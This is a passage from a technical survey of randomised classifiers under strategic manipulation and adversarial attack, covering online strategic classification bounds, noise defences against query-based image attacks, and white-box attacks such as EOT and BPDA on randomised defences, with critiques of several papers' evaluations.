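Suppose the owner uses the first rule with probability p, where p is at least ½. Raising the first feature is worth 2p, which exceeds the cost only if p is above 0.75. Raising both features costs 3 and is never worthwhile. At p = 0.8, everyone raises the first feature and passes with probability 0.8. The owner then wrongly rejects 18 per cent of the population and wrongly accepts 8 per cent, for an error of 26 per cent. At p = 0.5, nobody changes their features, so both rules reject everyone and the error is 90 per cent. Every mixture that gives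 both rules some probability has a higher error than either rule alone.

The proof wrongly assumes that people's best response to a rule is also the response that causes the owner the most errors. This would be true of an adversary who wanted errors, but qualified people who want acceptance can make a rule more accurate by responding to it. In the example, each rule classifies 90 per cent of people correctly if they have raised the feature it uses, and only 10 per cent if they have not.

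The proof also does not account for people who can bear the cost of satisfying both rules. It assumes that behaviour is harmless to the owner unless it is a best response to one of the rules alone. Raising both features is not a best response to either rule alone, yet it gets past both. The table shows how the error of the two-rule example changes with the share of qualified people and the cost of raising each feature.

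| Qualified people | Cost per feature | Response to an even mixture | Error of either rule alone | Error of an even mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.5 | Raise neither | 10% | 90% |
| 90% | 0.4 | Raise both | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 1.5 | Raise neither | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 0.4 | Raise both | 90% | 90% |

The mixture helps only in the third case, where most of the people it discourages are unqualified and satisfying both rules would cost more than acceptance is worth. Even there, an owner who could reject everyone would have the same error of 10 per cent. When satisfying both rules costs no more than acceptance is worth, people bear twice the cost and the owner gains nothing.

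Geary and Gouk suggest that mixing could discourage manipulation without reducing performance. In the first row of the table, mixing stops manipulation completely but reduces accuracy from 90 to 10 per cent. Before mixing rules, an owner therefore needs to know which people would stop changing their features, as well as how many.

Geary and Gouk also argue that learning the best mixture takes about as much data as learning the best single rule. This is plausible if people's behaviour is fixed, because a mixture's error is then an average of its members' errors. But behaviour depends on the mixture. To allow for this, the proof swaps the order of an average over possible data samples and a maximum over possible behaviours. For any one behaviour, the difference between the true error and the error in a sample averages zero. This swap would mean that the largest of these differences also averages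 zero, which is generally false. The conclusion may still hold, but this proof does not establish it.

### Learning a rule while people respond to it

The models so far assume that the owner knows how many people are qualified at each feature value. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2023) studies an owner who judges people one at a time and must learn the rule along the way. An adversary who knows the owner's current probabilities chooses who comes next. That person can move to a limited set of neighbouring feature values, and the owner sees only the features after the move.

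The owner has a list of deterministic rules and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. Regret is the number of mistakes the owner makes minus the number the best single rule on the list would have made if people had responded to that rule. If regret grows more slowly than the number of people, the owner's error rate eventually comes close to that of the best rule or falls below it. If regret grows in proportion to the number of people, the owner's error rate may always stay higher.

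Ahmadi and colleagues compare two ways of randomising. In the first, people respond to the published probabilities before the draw, as in Braverman and Garg's model. In the second, the adversary chooses the next person, then the owner draws a rule and shows it to that person, who responds to that rule.

They prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of people if people respond only to the probabilities. Suppose there is a central feature value with ten neighbours, and people can move between the centre and any neighbour for free, but no further. The list has ten rules, each of which accepts only one of the neighbours. The adversary chooses the next person as follows:

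- If the owner accepts people at the centre with probability ½ or more, the adversary sends an unqualified person from one of the neighbours, who can move to the centre.
- If the chance at the centre is lower but some neighbour has a chance of ½ or more, the adversary sends an unqualified person who is already there.
- If every chance is below ½, the adversary sends a qualified person from the centre.

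The owner errs with probability at least ½ on each person, so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 people is at least 500. But at most one of the ten rules errs on each person, so the best rule makes at most 100 mistakes. The adversary could force a deterministic owner to make a mistake on every person.

Costs reduce the errors an adversary can force but don't eliminate them. Ahmadi and colleagues show that the adversary can still force errors about a quarter of the time when each move costs slightly more than half the value of acceptance. For example, the owner could accept people at the centre with probability 0.75 and those at the neighbours with probability 0.25. Nobody would gain by moving, as in Braverman and Garg's most efficient rule. But the adversary can keep sending qualified people from the centre, a quarter of whom the rule rejects, or unqualified people from the neighbours,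 a quarter of whom it accepts.

### Why showing people the draw can help

If people see the rule before they respond, regret can grow more slowly than the number of people. Ahmadi and colleagues achieve this by occasionally accepting everyone. Nobody then has a reason to change their features, so the owner sees a person's true features and can work out how every rule on the list would have judged them. The adversary chooses the person before the draw and so cannot tell when this will happen.

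This result is consistent with the two-value example because the two use different standards. In that example, the random rule works only if people do not see the draw. If the owner showed it to them, people at 1 would move whenever the strict rule came up, and accuracy would fall from 0.75 to 0.5. Regret compares the owner's error with that of the best deterministic rule, and every deterministic rule here has an error of 0.5. Low regret therefore guarantees an error of about 0.5 at most, while hiding the draw achieves 0.25.

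Whether hiding or showing the random draw works better depends on who selects the people to be classified. With a stable population and known costs, hiding the draw can deter manipulation and beat every deterministic rule. If an adversary picks the hardest cases and the owner is still learning, showing the draw lets the owner approach the performance of the best deterministic rule. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) describes showing the draw as strictly more advantageous, which is true in the worst case but not for every population.

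The owner could also keep the whole rule secret, including the probabilities. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey of the field, defines the price of opacity as the difference in prediction error when people respond to an opaque rule rather than a transparent one. Geary and Gouk cite work in which people estimate a hidden rule from examples of its decisions, and the owner can lose considerable accuracy as a result. Secrecy can backfire partly because qualified people may not discover what they need to change. The survey describes a compromise in which the owner releases enough information for qualified people to pass, but too little for unqualified people to game the rule.

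### How much faster chance makes learning

Hutton and colleagues made learning faster by using information that the earlier algorithm ignored. If the owner rejects someone who has seen the rule, that person cannot have changed their features, since nobody changes them only to be rejected. Every rejection therefore reveals a person's true features, just as accepting everyone does.

Hutton and colleagues improved the bound on regret against an adversary who adapts to the owner's past decisions. With T people and n rules, the earlier bound was of order T^(3/4)·(log(T·n))^(1/4). Theirs is of order √(T·log n), which is the best possible even when nobody manipulates. For 10,000 people and 100 rules, leaving out constant factors, the bound falls from about 1,900 extra mistakes to about 210. The owner still has to accept everyone about 2 per cent of the time. Hutton and colleagues also prove that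 an owner who uses only rules on the list, and never accepts everyone, cannot always match this bound.

They also studied the easier case in which one rule on the list never errs. The owner keeps a list of the rules that have made no known mistakes and, for each new person, does one of two things:

1. With a small probability p, the owner accepts everyone, sees the person's true features and removes every rule that would have judged them wrongly.
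2. Otherwise, the owner draws one of the remaining rules at random and applies it.

If many of the remaining rules would misjudge the next person, the first option removes many of them, and if few would, the second option is unlikely to make a mistake. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most p·T + ((1 − p)/p)·ln n. For 1,000 people and 1,000 rules, choosing p = 0.083 gives a bound of about 159. An owner who tried the rules one by one and dropped each after its first mistake could make 999 mistakes.

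This advantage does not last. Hutton and colleagues construct a case in which the adversary keeps sending an unqualified person who can get past every rule except one. Each mistake then eliminates only one rule, so the owner has to find the right one by trial and error. The adversary also punishes an owner who tries to avoid this by using rules from outside the list. Even with randomisation, the expected number of mistakes is at least of order n or √T, whichever is smaller. With 100 rules, and again leaving out constant factors, randomising can therefore reduce the order of the number of mistakes only for roughly the first 10,000 people. After that, the lower bound is of the same order as for a deterministic owner.

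All of these algorithms require the owner to know which changes people can make. Hutton and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, without this knowledge, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of rules, which is far faster than logarithmic growth. They consider the assumption reasonable when experts can list the possible changes, such as the ways a loan applicant can alter a credit record.

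## Noise against attackers who see only outputs

In most models of strategic classification, people know the rule in advance, but an attacker who sees only outputs has to learn it by querying the classifier. Noise makes each output less informative, so the attacker needs more queries to learn the same amount.

### How an attacker learns from outputs

Suppose an online service scores a photograph of a cat 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog". The attacker tracks the margin, which is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. It starts at 0.50, and the attack succeeds once it falls below zero. In a method called random search, the attacker changes a few pixels, submits the photograph again and gets a margin of 0.49. Because the margin fell, the attacker keeps that change and tries another.

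The Square attack is an efficient random search that changes square patches of the image. Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (*Random Logit Scaling*, 2026) ran it on CIFAR-10 photographs against an undefended ResNet-18, letting it change each pixel by up to 5 per cent of its range. The attack always succeeded, after 115 queries on average.

Other attacks estimate the gradient, the direction in which the margin changes fastest. If f(x) is the margin at x, u a random direction and μ the length of a small step, each pair of queries gives the estimate

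[f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ · u.

The attacker averages this over several directions and moves the image the opposite way to reduce the margin. NES is an early attack of this kind.

Both methods depend on small differences between the outputs at nearby inputs. If the owner adds fresh noise to every output, the attacker sees the true difference plus the difference between two noise values, which may be much larger.

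Some services return only the label. The attacker can then start with a heavily altered photograph that the service mislabels, and look for mislabelled photographs closer to the original.

### The price of averaging

An attacker can reduce the noise by submitting each input many times and averaging the answers. Let d be the true difference between the outputs at two inputs, and s the standard deviation of the noise in one answer. The average of n answers has a variance of s²/n, so the difference between two such averages has a variance of 2s²/n and a standard error of s·√(2/n). For d to equal two standard errors, the attacker needs

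n = 8s²/d²

queries at each input. With d = 0.01 and s = 0.1, this is 800, compared with one query at each input if there is no noise. Noise therefore multiplies the price of learning but does not make learning impossible. Doubling the noise quadruples the price, and an attacker who makes changes large enough to double d cuts it to a quarter.

An attacker who averages repeated outputs can learn how likely each label is, but not which label the next draw will give. This is consistent with Vorobeychik and Li's result about imperfect copies of a random mixture.

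With the 800 queries, the attacker gets the right answer about 98 per cent of the time, but many attacks need less certainty than that. With one query at each input, the attacker would still be right about 53 per cent of the time, and this slight advantage accumulates over many steps. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, NES used 30 queries for each step on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet, which was enough to cancel much of the noise without repeating any query.

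In *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023) analyse how often noise makes a random search misjudge whether a change helps. In their linear approximation, the probability is arctan(N/C)/π, where N is the standard deviation of the noise in the measured difference and C is the standard deviation of the true differences. The attacker misjudges a quarter of the changes when N equals C, and about 47 per cent when N is ten times C. The probability never exceeds one half, the error rate of random guessing.

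In *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021) study noise on the input and also find that the ratio of the owner's noise to the attacker's step matters most. They prove an upper bound on the number of queries an attacker needs, and this bound grows roughly with the square of the ratio. An attacker may need fewer queries than the bound, so the case for the defence rests mainly on experiments.

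### Random answers near a threshold

This defence was proposed for watermark detectors before it was studied for neural networks. A watermark detector checks images for a hidden mark, and an attacker can query it repeatedly to learn how to remove the mark. In 1998, Jean-Paul Linnartz and Marten van Dijk studied this attack and proposed that the detector decide at random when its measurement is close to the threshold, where its answers would otherwise reveal the most.

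*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) describes a similar proposal from 2006, in which a classifier picks the label at random, weighted by its confidence. According to the paper, this makes evasion harder but lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking.

The fraud filter with a limit drawn uniformly between 0.10 and 0.18 also accepts or rejects at random when an order's score falls in that range. Suppose a fraudster wants to know whether using an older account lowers an order's score from 0.14 to 0.13. If it does, the chance of passing rises from 0.5 to 0.625, so d is 0.125. The standard deviation of a single accept-or-reject answer is about 0.5, so the fraudster needs about 128 orders with the older account and 128 without. With a fixed limit between the two scores, one order of each kind would be enough.

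Spreading the randomness evenly over all inputs works much less well. Sethi and colleagues mention a filter that gives the correct answer with probability 0.8. This makes a fifth of its decisions wrong, yet an attacker who submits an input nine times and takes the majority answer still learns the correct one 98 per cent of the time.

### Noise on inputs and internal features

An owner can add noise to the input, to the features that the network computes in its inner layers, or to the scores it returns. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, report that a little input noise can neutralise most query attacks with almost no loss of accuracy. Qin and colleagues reply that this overestimates how well small noise protects, because an attacker can take larger steps. When the NES attack took steps as large as the owner's noise, it almost never failed on CIFAR-10.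 On ImageNet, however, increasing the steps from 0.01 to 0.05 raised its failure rate from 5 to 23 per cent, because the gradient estimates became less accurate.

Qin and colleagues also tested averaging with a fixed budget of 10,000 queries per image. Averaging ten outputs at each input raised the Square attack's success rate from 70 to 88 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 65 to 83 per cent on ImageNet. It helped NES slightly on CIFAR-10 but lowered its success rate on ImageNet from 24 to 22 per cent. NES already averages over directions, and repeating queries left it with fewer steps. With ten times the budget, averaging raised its success rate on ImageNet to 31 per cent.

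Nguyen and colleagues compared input noise with feature noise, adjusting both so that they reduced clean accuracy by about the same amount. For a VGG19 network on CIFAR-10, either kind lowered it from 96.3 to 94.9 per cent. The table shows the percentage of 1,000 images that the network still labelled correctly after an attack with up to 10,000 queries per image. The SignHunter attack estimates only whether each pixel should become brighter or darker.

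| Defence | Attacker averages | Square | SignHunter | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | no | 0.1 | 0.3 | 16.6 |
| Input noise | no | 27.1 | 21.8 | 58.0 |
| Input noise | 10 answers | 3.2 | 7.6 | 78.8 |
| Feature noise | no | 58.4 | 42.4 | 77.9 |
| Feature noise | 10 answers | 23.1 | 17.0 | 86.0 |

Averaging removes most of the protection against Square and SignHunter, though feature noise still does better than input noise. Nguyen and colleagues explain that, for the same loss of accuracy, noise in the deeper layers can hide more of the attacker's signal. Feature noise had a smaller advantage on ImageNet, and with a ResNet-50 and a loss of about one percentage point of clean accuracy, input noise did better against Square, with 39.5 per cent of images still classified correctly compared with 36.0 per cent for feature noise.

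Input noise also worked better than feature noise against SignFlip, an attack that uses only the predicted labels. The VGG19 network labelled 86.0 per cent of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly with input noise, 76.5 per cent with feature noise and 6.4 per cent with no defence.

Noise works better when added to an adversarially trained network than when used instead of adversarial training. Qin and colleagues let the attacker choose the best step size and amount of averaging for each defence. On CIFAR-10, the Square attack then succeeded 88 per cent of the time against an ordinary network with input noise, 50 per cent against an adversarially trained network, and 27 per cent against an adversarially trained network with input noise. Adding noise lowered the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 89.5 to 87.4 per cent.

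Qin and colleagues also object to randomised smoothing, because the owner averages the noisy outputs, which the attacker would otherwise have to do. The certified radius still holds, but smoothing does little to slow an attacker learning from the scores.

### Random scores

Before a network computes probabilities, it gives each label a raw number called a logit. In random logit scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues proposed in July 2026, the owner multiplies all the logits by the same positive random factor m, drawn afresh for each query. This raises the ratio between any two labels' probabilities to the power m, so the ranking of the labels and the clean accuracy do not change. If three labels have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the reported probability of the top label is about 0.47 when m is 0.5 and about 0.999 when m is 10.

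Dashtbani and colleagues compared this with earlier defences on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18. The table shows the Square attack's success rate in per cent. In the first results column, the attacker can make 10,000 queries without averaging; in the others, the attacker averages 10, 25 or 100 answers at each input. Without a defence, the success rate was 100 per cent.

| Randomness in | Change in clean accuracy (points) | No averaging | 10 answers | 25 answers | 100 answers |
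|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | −3.4 | 79 | 74 | 95 | 85 |
| Features | −0.6 | 71 | 72 | 85 | 84 |
| Scores, added noise | −0.4 | 66 | 70 | 87 | 84 |
| Scores, m from 0.5 to 10 | 0 | 60 | 55 | 62 | 74 |
| Scores, m from 0.5 to 1000 | 0 | 43 | 43 | 76 | 73 |

With the wide range of m, averaging ten answers does not help the attacker, but averaging 25 raises the success rate from 43 to 76 per cent. Averaging 100 is no better, probably because each step then uses so many queries that the attacker can take only a few steps.

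Dashtbani and colleagues also found that raising the query budget from 5,000 to 10,000 increased the attack's success rate by only about two percentage points, which they took as a sign of genuine robustness. But they tested the attack without averaging, so the result mainly shows that giving an unsuitable attack more queries helps little.

The wide range also works partly by hiding the scores. In the example with three labels, more than nine draws in ten would give the top label a probability that a computer rounds to exactly 1. The attacker then learns little more than the label, which an owner could achieve without randomness by returning only labels. On ImageNet, the wide range reduced the Square attack's success rate from 100 to 49 per cent. The successful attacks took only 14 queries on average, which suggests that they succeeded mostly on images that were easy to attack.

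With three or more labels, an attacker who knows the method may not need to average at all, because m cancels out of a simple ratio. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the original logits of the top three labels, the attacker can calculate

(m·z₁ − m·z₂) / (m·z₁ − m·z₃) = (z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃).

The ratio is the same for every m and reaches zero when the top two labels have equal logits, so the attacker could use it instead of the margin to measure progress. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, which are all the attacker needs to calculate the ratio. If the service returns probabilities instead, differences between their logarithms give the same ratio, unless rounding has reduced the smaller probabilities to zero. The paper's tests used averaging, so they do not show how well the method would withstand this attack. Independent noise on each logit would not cancel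 out in the ratio, but it could change the label.

Random scaling also does nothing against attackers who use only labels. Dashtbani and colleagues accept this limitation because such attacks usually need many more queries. But in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, a label-only attack called RayS was more effective than the attacks that used scores.

The scores also become less accurate for honest users who rely on them. Scaling with m between 0.5 and 10 raised the average gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy from 2.7 to 4.0 percentage points.

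### Misleading scores without randomness

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, October 2026) describes a deterministic defence of this kind. For each input, the owner computes how the true margin changes with the pixels, then adjusts the returned scores so that they point an attacker in a different direction. The top label stays the same, and the total change to the scores is limited. The theory includes a random switch between true and altered scores, but Javeri and colleagues conclude that the owner should always return the altered ones, so repeating a query gives the same answer each time.

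When limited to 1,000 queries per image, the Square attack succeeded on 31 per cent of CIFAR-10 images against gradient confusion, 47 per cent against random logit scaling and 81 per cent against input noise. These figures are not comparable with those for 10,000 queries. Neither gradient confusion nor random logit scaling reduced clean accuracy, but gradient confusion made the classifier about 15 per cent slower.

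Averaging cannot correct a deterministic distortion, but an attacker may learn its pattern. AAA, an older deterministic defence, reshapes the scores so that the margin seems to rise and fall in waves. Dashtbani and colleagues defeated it with the Pendulum attack, which reverses direction whenever it stops making progress. This technique raised the Square attack's success rate against AAA on CIFAR-10 from 46 to 81 per cent.

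Javeri and colleagues tested their own method, gradient confusion, against averaging and Pendulum on ImageNet, using a different type of network called a vision transformer. They report a worst-case attack success rate of 30 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for random logit scaling. But the ordinary Square attack had already succeeded 34 per cent of the time against gradient confusion on the same network, and an attacker can always choose it, so the advantage over random scaling may be small. Neither averaging nor Pendulum was designed to defeat gradient confusion, so these tests provide little evidence about an attacker who knows how it alters the scores.

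### When a higher price matters

Suppose the Square attack needs 115 queries without noise and 800 times as many with it, or 92,000. At an invented price of $1 per 1,000 queries, the cost rises from about 12 cents to $92. If the service also limits each account to 1,000 queries a day, the attack takes 92 days from one account. But an attacker with a hundred free accounts could finish in a day, and one who accepts less certainty at each step needs fewer queries.

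How well noise protects a classifier therefore depends largely on query limits. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests with feature noise, the Square attack averaged ten answers at each input, and the VGG19 network labelled 47 per cent of images correctly when the attack had 1,000 queries but only 23 per cent when it had 10,000. An owner who cannot limit or charge for queries should expect a patient attacker to reduce accuracy at least as far as the lower figure.

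Noise also makes attackers easier to detect, since they must submit the same input many times to average out the noise. Qin and colleagues describe detectors that compare each new query with earlier ones. These work because an attacker's queries resemble one another more than ordinary users' queries do. The attacker can evade such a detector by leaving long gaps between similar queries, which forces the owner to store and search a long history. The attacker could also vary the repeats slightly to defeat a detector that looks only for exact copies.

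Bans, like the penalties in the earlier fraud examples, do little against attackers who can open new accounts for free. The number of queries an attack takes also matters less if the attacker can reuse what they reveal. Someone altering photographs usually has to run a new search for each one, while a fraudster who learns that older accounts get lower scores can use this on every later order until the owner changes the model.

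## Attackers who know the distribution

A white-box attacker knows everything about the classifier except the next random draw and can run their own copy of it, so limits on queries do not slow them. Many randomised image classifiers have still appeared to withstand such attacks in tests, often because the attacks handled the randomness badly.

### How fresh draws mislead a search

When a classifier makes a fresh random draw at every step of a projected gradient descent attack, each gradient comes from a slightly different classifier. A change that raises the loss for one draw may lower it for the next, so the steps partly cancel out. The attack can then end at an image that the classifier labels correctly, even though another image within the allowed amount of change would fool it on almost every draw.

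Suppose brightening a certain pixel raises the loss by 0.1 per unit on average, but this slope varies between draws and follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The gradient from a single draw then has the correct sign only 54 per cent of the time. Averaging 30 draws raises this to 71 per cent, and averaging 1,000 raises it to 99.9 per cent.

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is an attack that uses such averages. The attacker looks for the input that does best against the whole distribution:

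max over x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε of E_θ [ L(f_θ(x′), y) ].

Here θ is the draw, f_θ is the classifier that it produces and L is the loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate the direction of each step from m draws:

∇E_θ [ L(f_θ(x′), y) ] ≈ (1/m) · Σ ∇L(f_θⱼ(x′), y), with j running from 1 to m.

An attack with k steps and m draws per step therefore needs k·m gradients, for example 30,000 for 1,000 steps with 30 draws each. The attacker only needs a sample of the possible draws, however many there are.

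### The defences that failed in 2018

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-tested nine defences from a leading machine learning conference. They concluded that seven, including several that used randomness, relied on obfuscated gradients, which obstruct the attacker's search without removing the weak inputs. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

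One of these, by Xie and others, resized each photograph at random and placed it at a random position in a larger frame, which allowed about 12,500 combinations of size and position. When its designers attacked it using a small, fixed set of these combinations, it still classified 32.8 per cent of images correctly. They dismissed an attack on a larger set as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the figure to 0.0 per cent. The designers' attack had found changes that worked for the few combinations in their set but not for others.

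Guo and others had tried transforming each image in several ways, including cropping it at random, deleting random pixels and filling them in again, and rebuilding it from patches of clean photographs. The best versions were right more than 60 per cent of the time in the designers' tests, but their accuracy fell to zero in the new tests. Some of these transformations have no usable gradient, so the attackers ran the real transformation but computed the gradient as if it had left the image unchanged, a shortcut called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

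The original tests of stochastic activation pruning, which switches off a random selection of a network's neurons, used an attack that took a single step. A later attack that took many steps, and averaged ten random draws at each, reduced the defended network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9 per cent when each pixel could change by up to 1.5 per cent of its range, and to 0 per cent when the limit was 3.1 per cent.

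Athalye and colleagues also achieved a 100 per cent success rate against the defence by Xie and others, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws. A single altered image could fool nearly every draw, so hiding the draw gave this defence almost none of the protection it gives in matching pennies.

### Many small steps also average

EOT is often unnecessary. In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) reran earlier EOT attacks using only one draw per step, and adjusted the number and size of the steps. The table shows the number of gradients each attack used per image and its success rate in per cent.

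| Defence by | Gradients with EOT | Success | Gradients without EOT | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and others | 30,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 99.0 |
| Xie and others | 30,000 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Dhillon and others (activation pruning) | 5,000 | 100 | 500 | 100 |
| Xiao and others | 100,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 98.4 |
| Roth and others | 4,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 96.1 |

They also tested a defence that rotates each photograph by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. An attack with ten steps and five draws per step succeeded on all 1,000 images, as did one with 50 steps and one draw per step.

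The pixel example shows why this works. An attacker who uses one draw per step moves the pixel the right way 54 per cent of the time. After ten steps, the expected progress is less than one step, which random drift easily outweighs. After 1,000 steps, the expected progress is about 80 steps, well above the typical drift of about 32. The steps have to be small, or a few wrong ones will carry the pixel across its whole permitted range.

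An attack with one draw per step may therefore fail only because the tester used too few steps or made them too large. Gao and colleagues still recommend EOT for classifiers with a lot of randomness, where it helps.

### Learning to tolerate the randomness

Owners who add a lot of randomness usually have to train the network on randomly transformed images, or it makes too many mistakes on ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues argue that this training also removes the protection, because if the network gives the same label whichever transformation is drawn, the random step doesn't make it harder to attack.

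They illustrate this with two classes of points on a line, distributed in bell curves centred on −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended rule labels a point by its sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 to each point before applying the same rule. The owner can then restore accuracy by moving the boundary from 0 to 1, as training on the shifted points would do, and by taking a majority vote over many draws. The table gives the results of their formulas when the random number has a standard deviation of 1 and the attacker can move each point by 0.5.

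| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Correct decisions that survive the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random shift, boundary moved | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, the share of correct decisions that remain correct under attack. That share rises when the owner adds the random shift, falls when the owner moves the boundary, and returns to its original value with the vote. They prove that this trade-off always holds in their setting.

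The last column shows that, under attack, both random versions are right less often than the undefended rule. The middle column improves only because it leaves out the many points that the random versions get wrong without an attack. The lower accuracy under attack agrees with the threshold theorem, since a random shift on a line is equivalent to a random threshold on a single score.

Gao and colleagues report the same pattern for images. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, robustness fell when they trained the network further on images processed by its own defence. But their proof covers only the simple setting. A network could learn to ignore the random step on ordinary photographs while the step still changed its output on attacked ones. The defence would then keep some of its value.

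### Purification

Purification tries to do this by undoing the attacker's changes before the network classifies the image. PixelDefend, an early version, used a model of ordinary images to replace each image with a more probable one nearby. Its designers reported 46 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. They considered an attack on the whole system impractical because computing gradients through the many steps of purification took a lot of computation and the gradients shrank towards zero. Athalye and colleagues bypassed both problems with BPDA and reduced accuracy to 9 per cent.

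Newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images. They add random noise to the input and then remove it in many small steps, ideally removing the attacker's changes too. Gao and colleagues include DiffPure, a well-known 2022 method of this kind, among the defences their argument applies to.

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) quote an accuracy of 71.29 per cent for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under attack, and 70.47 per cent for a method from Lee and Kim's 2023 paper on evaluating diffusion purification. Both figures come from the random version of AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks. This version runs two gradient attacks, typically with 20 draws per step, and omits two attacks from the standard version, including the Square attack.

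An attack gives only an upper limit on a classifier's true robustness, and for purification this limit may be far too high. The attacker has to compute gradients through every denoising step for every draw, so testers are tempted to approximate the gradients or use few draws. After what happened to PixelDefend, the 71.29 per cent should count as provisional until attacks with accurate gradients, more draws and more steps give a similar figure.

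Even if purification works, randomness may not be the reason. A process that removed an attacker's changes could do so with the same noise every time. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) reports that the random defences it covers were no less robust when made deterministic.

### How to test a random defence

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends attacking the average over many random draws, and also fixing a single draw to check that the attack then succeeds. If the attack fails even without randomness, it is probably faulty. Once it works, the tester can gradually bring the randomness back and check that the success rate starts to fall.

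Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is failing to find weak inputs that exist:

- an attack that takes one step does better than one that takes many;
- attacks that do not use the network's gradients do better than attacks that do;
- the attack does not always succeed when it can change the image without limit;
- random guessing finds weak inputs that the gradient attack misses;
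- allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

Designers of new defences began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list does not cover every way randomness can obstruct a search, so a defence can pass all five checks and still be weak.

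Testers also have to distinguish between an attack that takes more computation and one that is less effective. *On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) describes attacks that defeated three random defences but needed more steps or larger changes to the input when the defence used more randomness. The need for larger changes helps the owner if the attacker can make only small ones. Athalye and colleagues argue that extra steps do not help, since a defence is no more robust if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one.

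### Oscillators that start at random

Habibi and colleagues built an image classifier from units that behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards its own state. The classifier is randomised because the oscillators start in random states. The researchers first trained it to predict one altered view of an image from another, then taught it the labels. They used neither adversarial training nor purification. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 86.81 per cent on clean images and 76.63 per cent under the random version of AutoAttack, which used 20 draws per step and could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range.

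Habibi and colleagues tested their defence more widely than the designers of the 2018 defences had tested theirs. Projected gradient descent, with five draws per step and five restarts, reduced accuracy to 79.80 per cent after 10 steps, 76.51 per cent after 50 and 76.10 per cent after 100. The Square attack, which uses only the classifier's scores, left accuracy at 81.81 per cent. They take the Square attack's weaker result as evidence that the gradients are informative, because an attack that ignores informative gradients should do worse than one that uses them.

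Their transfer test suggests the opposite. They prepared altered images using an ordinary ResNet-50 and submitted them to the oscillator network, whose accuracy fell to 70.59 per cent. This attack caused 16.2 percentage points of new errors relative to clean accuracy, while AutoAttack caused only 10.2 despite having full access to the network. A transfer attack outperforming one with full access is the second warning sign on the list by Athalye and colleagues. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks might reduce accuracy further.

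So the classifier's robust accuracy is at most 70.59 per cent, which removes its claimed lead of 5.34 points over DiffPure. It could be much lower, because an ordinary ResNet-50 is a poor guide to a network built from oscillators. All the tests that limited the change per pixel set the limit at 8/255, so they do not show whether accuracy drops to zero when the attacker can make larger changes.

The experiments also give little reason to attribute the robustness to chance. A version whose oscillators always started in the same states scored 76.81 per cent under attack, about the same as the random one, although some other training settings differed. The dimension of the oscillators mattered far more. Raising it from two to four increased clean accuracy to 92.06 per cent but reduced accuracy under attack to 0.03 per cent. Habibi and colleagues suggest that only low-dimensional oscillators suppress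 an attacker's changes. Another possibility is that the attack is worse at finding inputs that fool the two-dimensional version. A transfer attack from a similar oscillator network could help to distinguish these explanations.

### Averaging over every shift

Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift an image by a few pixels in every direction, compute the network's internal features for each shifted copy, move the features back into place and average them. Shifts of up to three pixels each way produce 49 copies. Despite the word "stochastic" in its name, the version they tested is deterministic. It uses every shift in the set each time, so an attacker who knows the method has no random draw to guess.

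They applied it to an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The middle column counts an image as correct only if it is classified correctly under every attack in a small set, and the last column shows accuracy under the standard AutoAttack. In the last row, the attacker computes gradients through all the shifts.

| Classifier and attacker | 100-step gradient attack | Worst of several attacks | AutoAttack |
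|---|---|---|---|
| Without shifts | 46.37 | 45.90 | 44.11 |
| With shifts, attacker ignores them | 55.17 | 53.68 | 49.78 |
| With shifts, attacker uses them | 52.39 | 50.95 | not reported |

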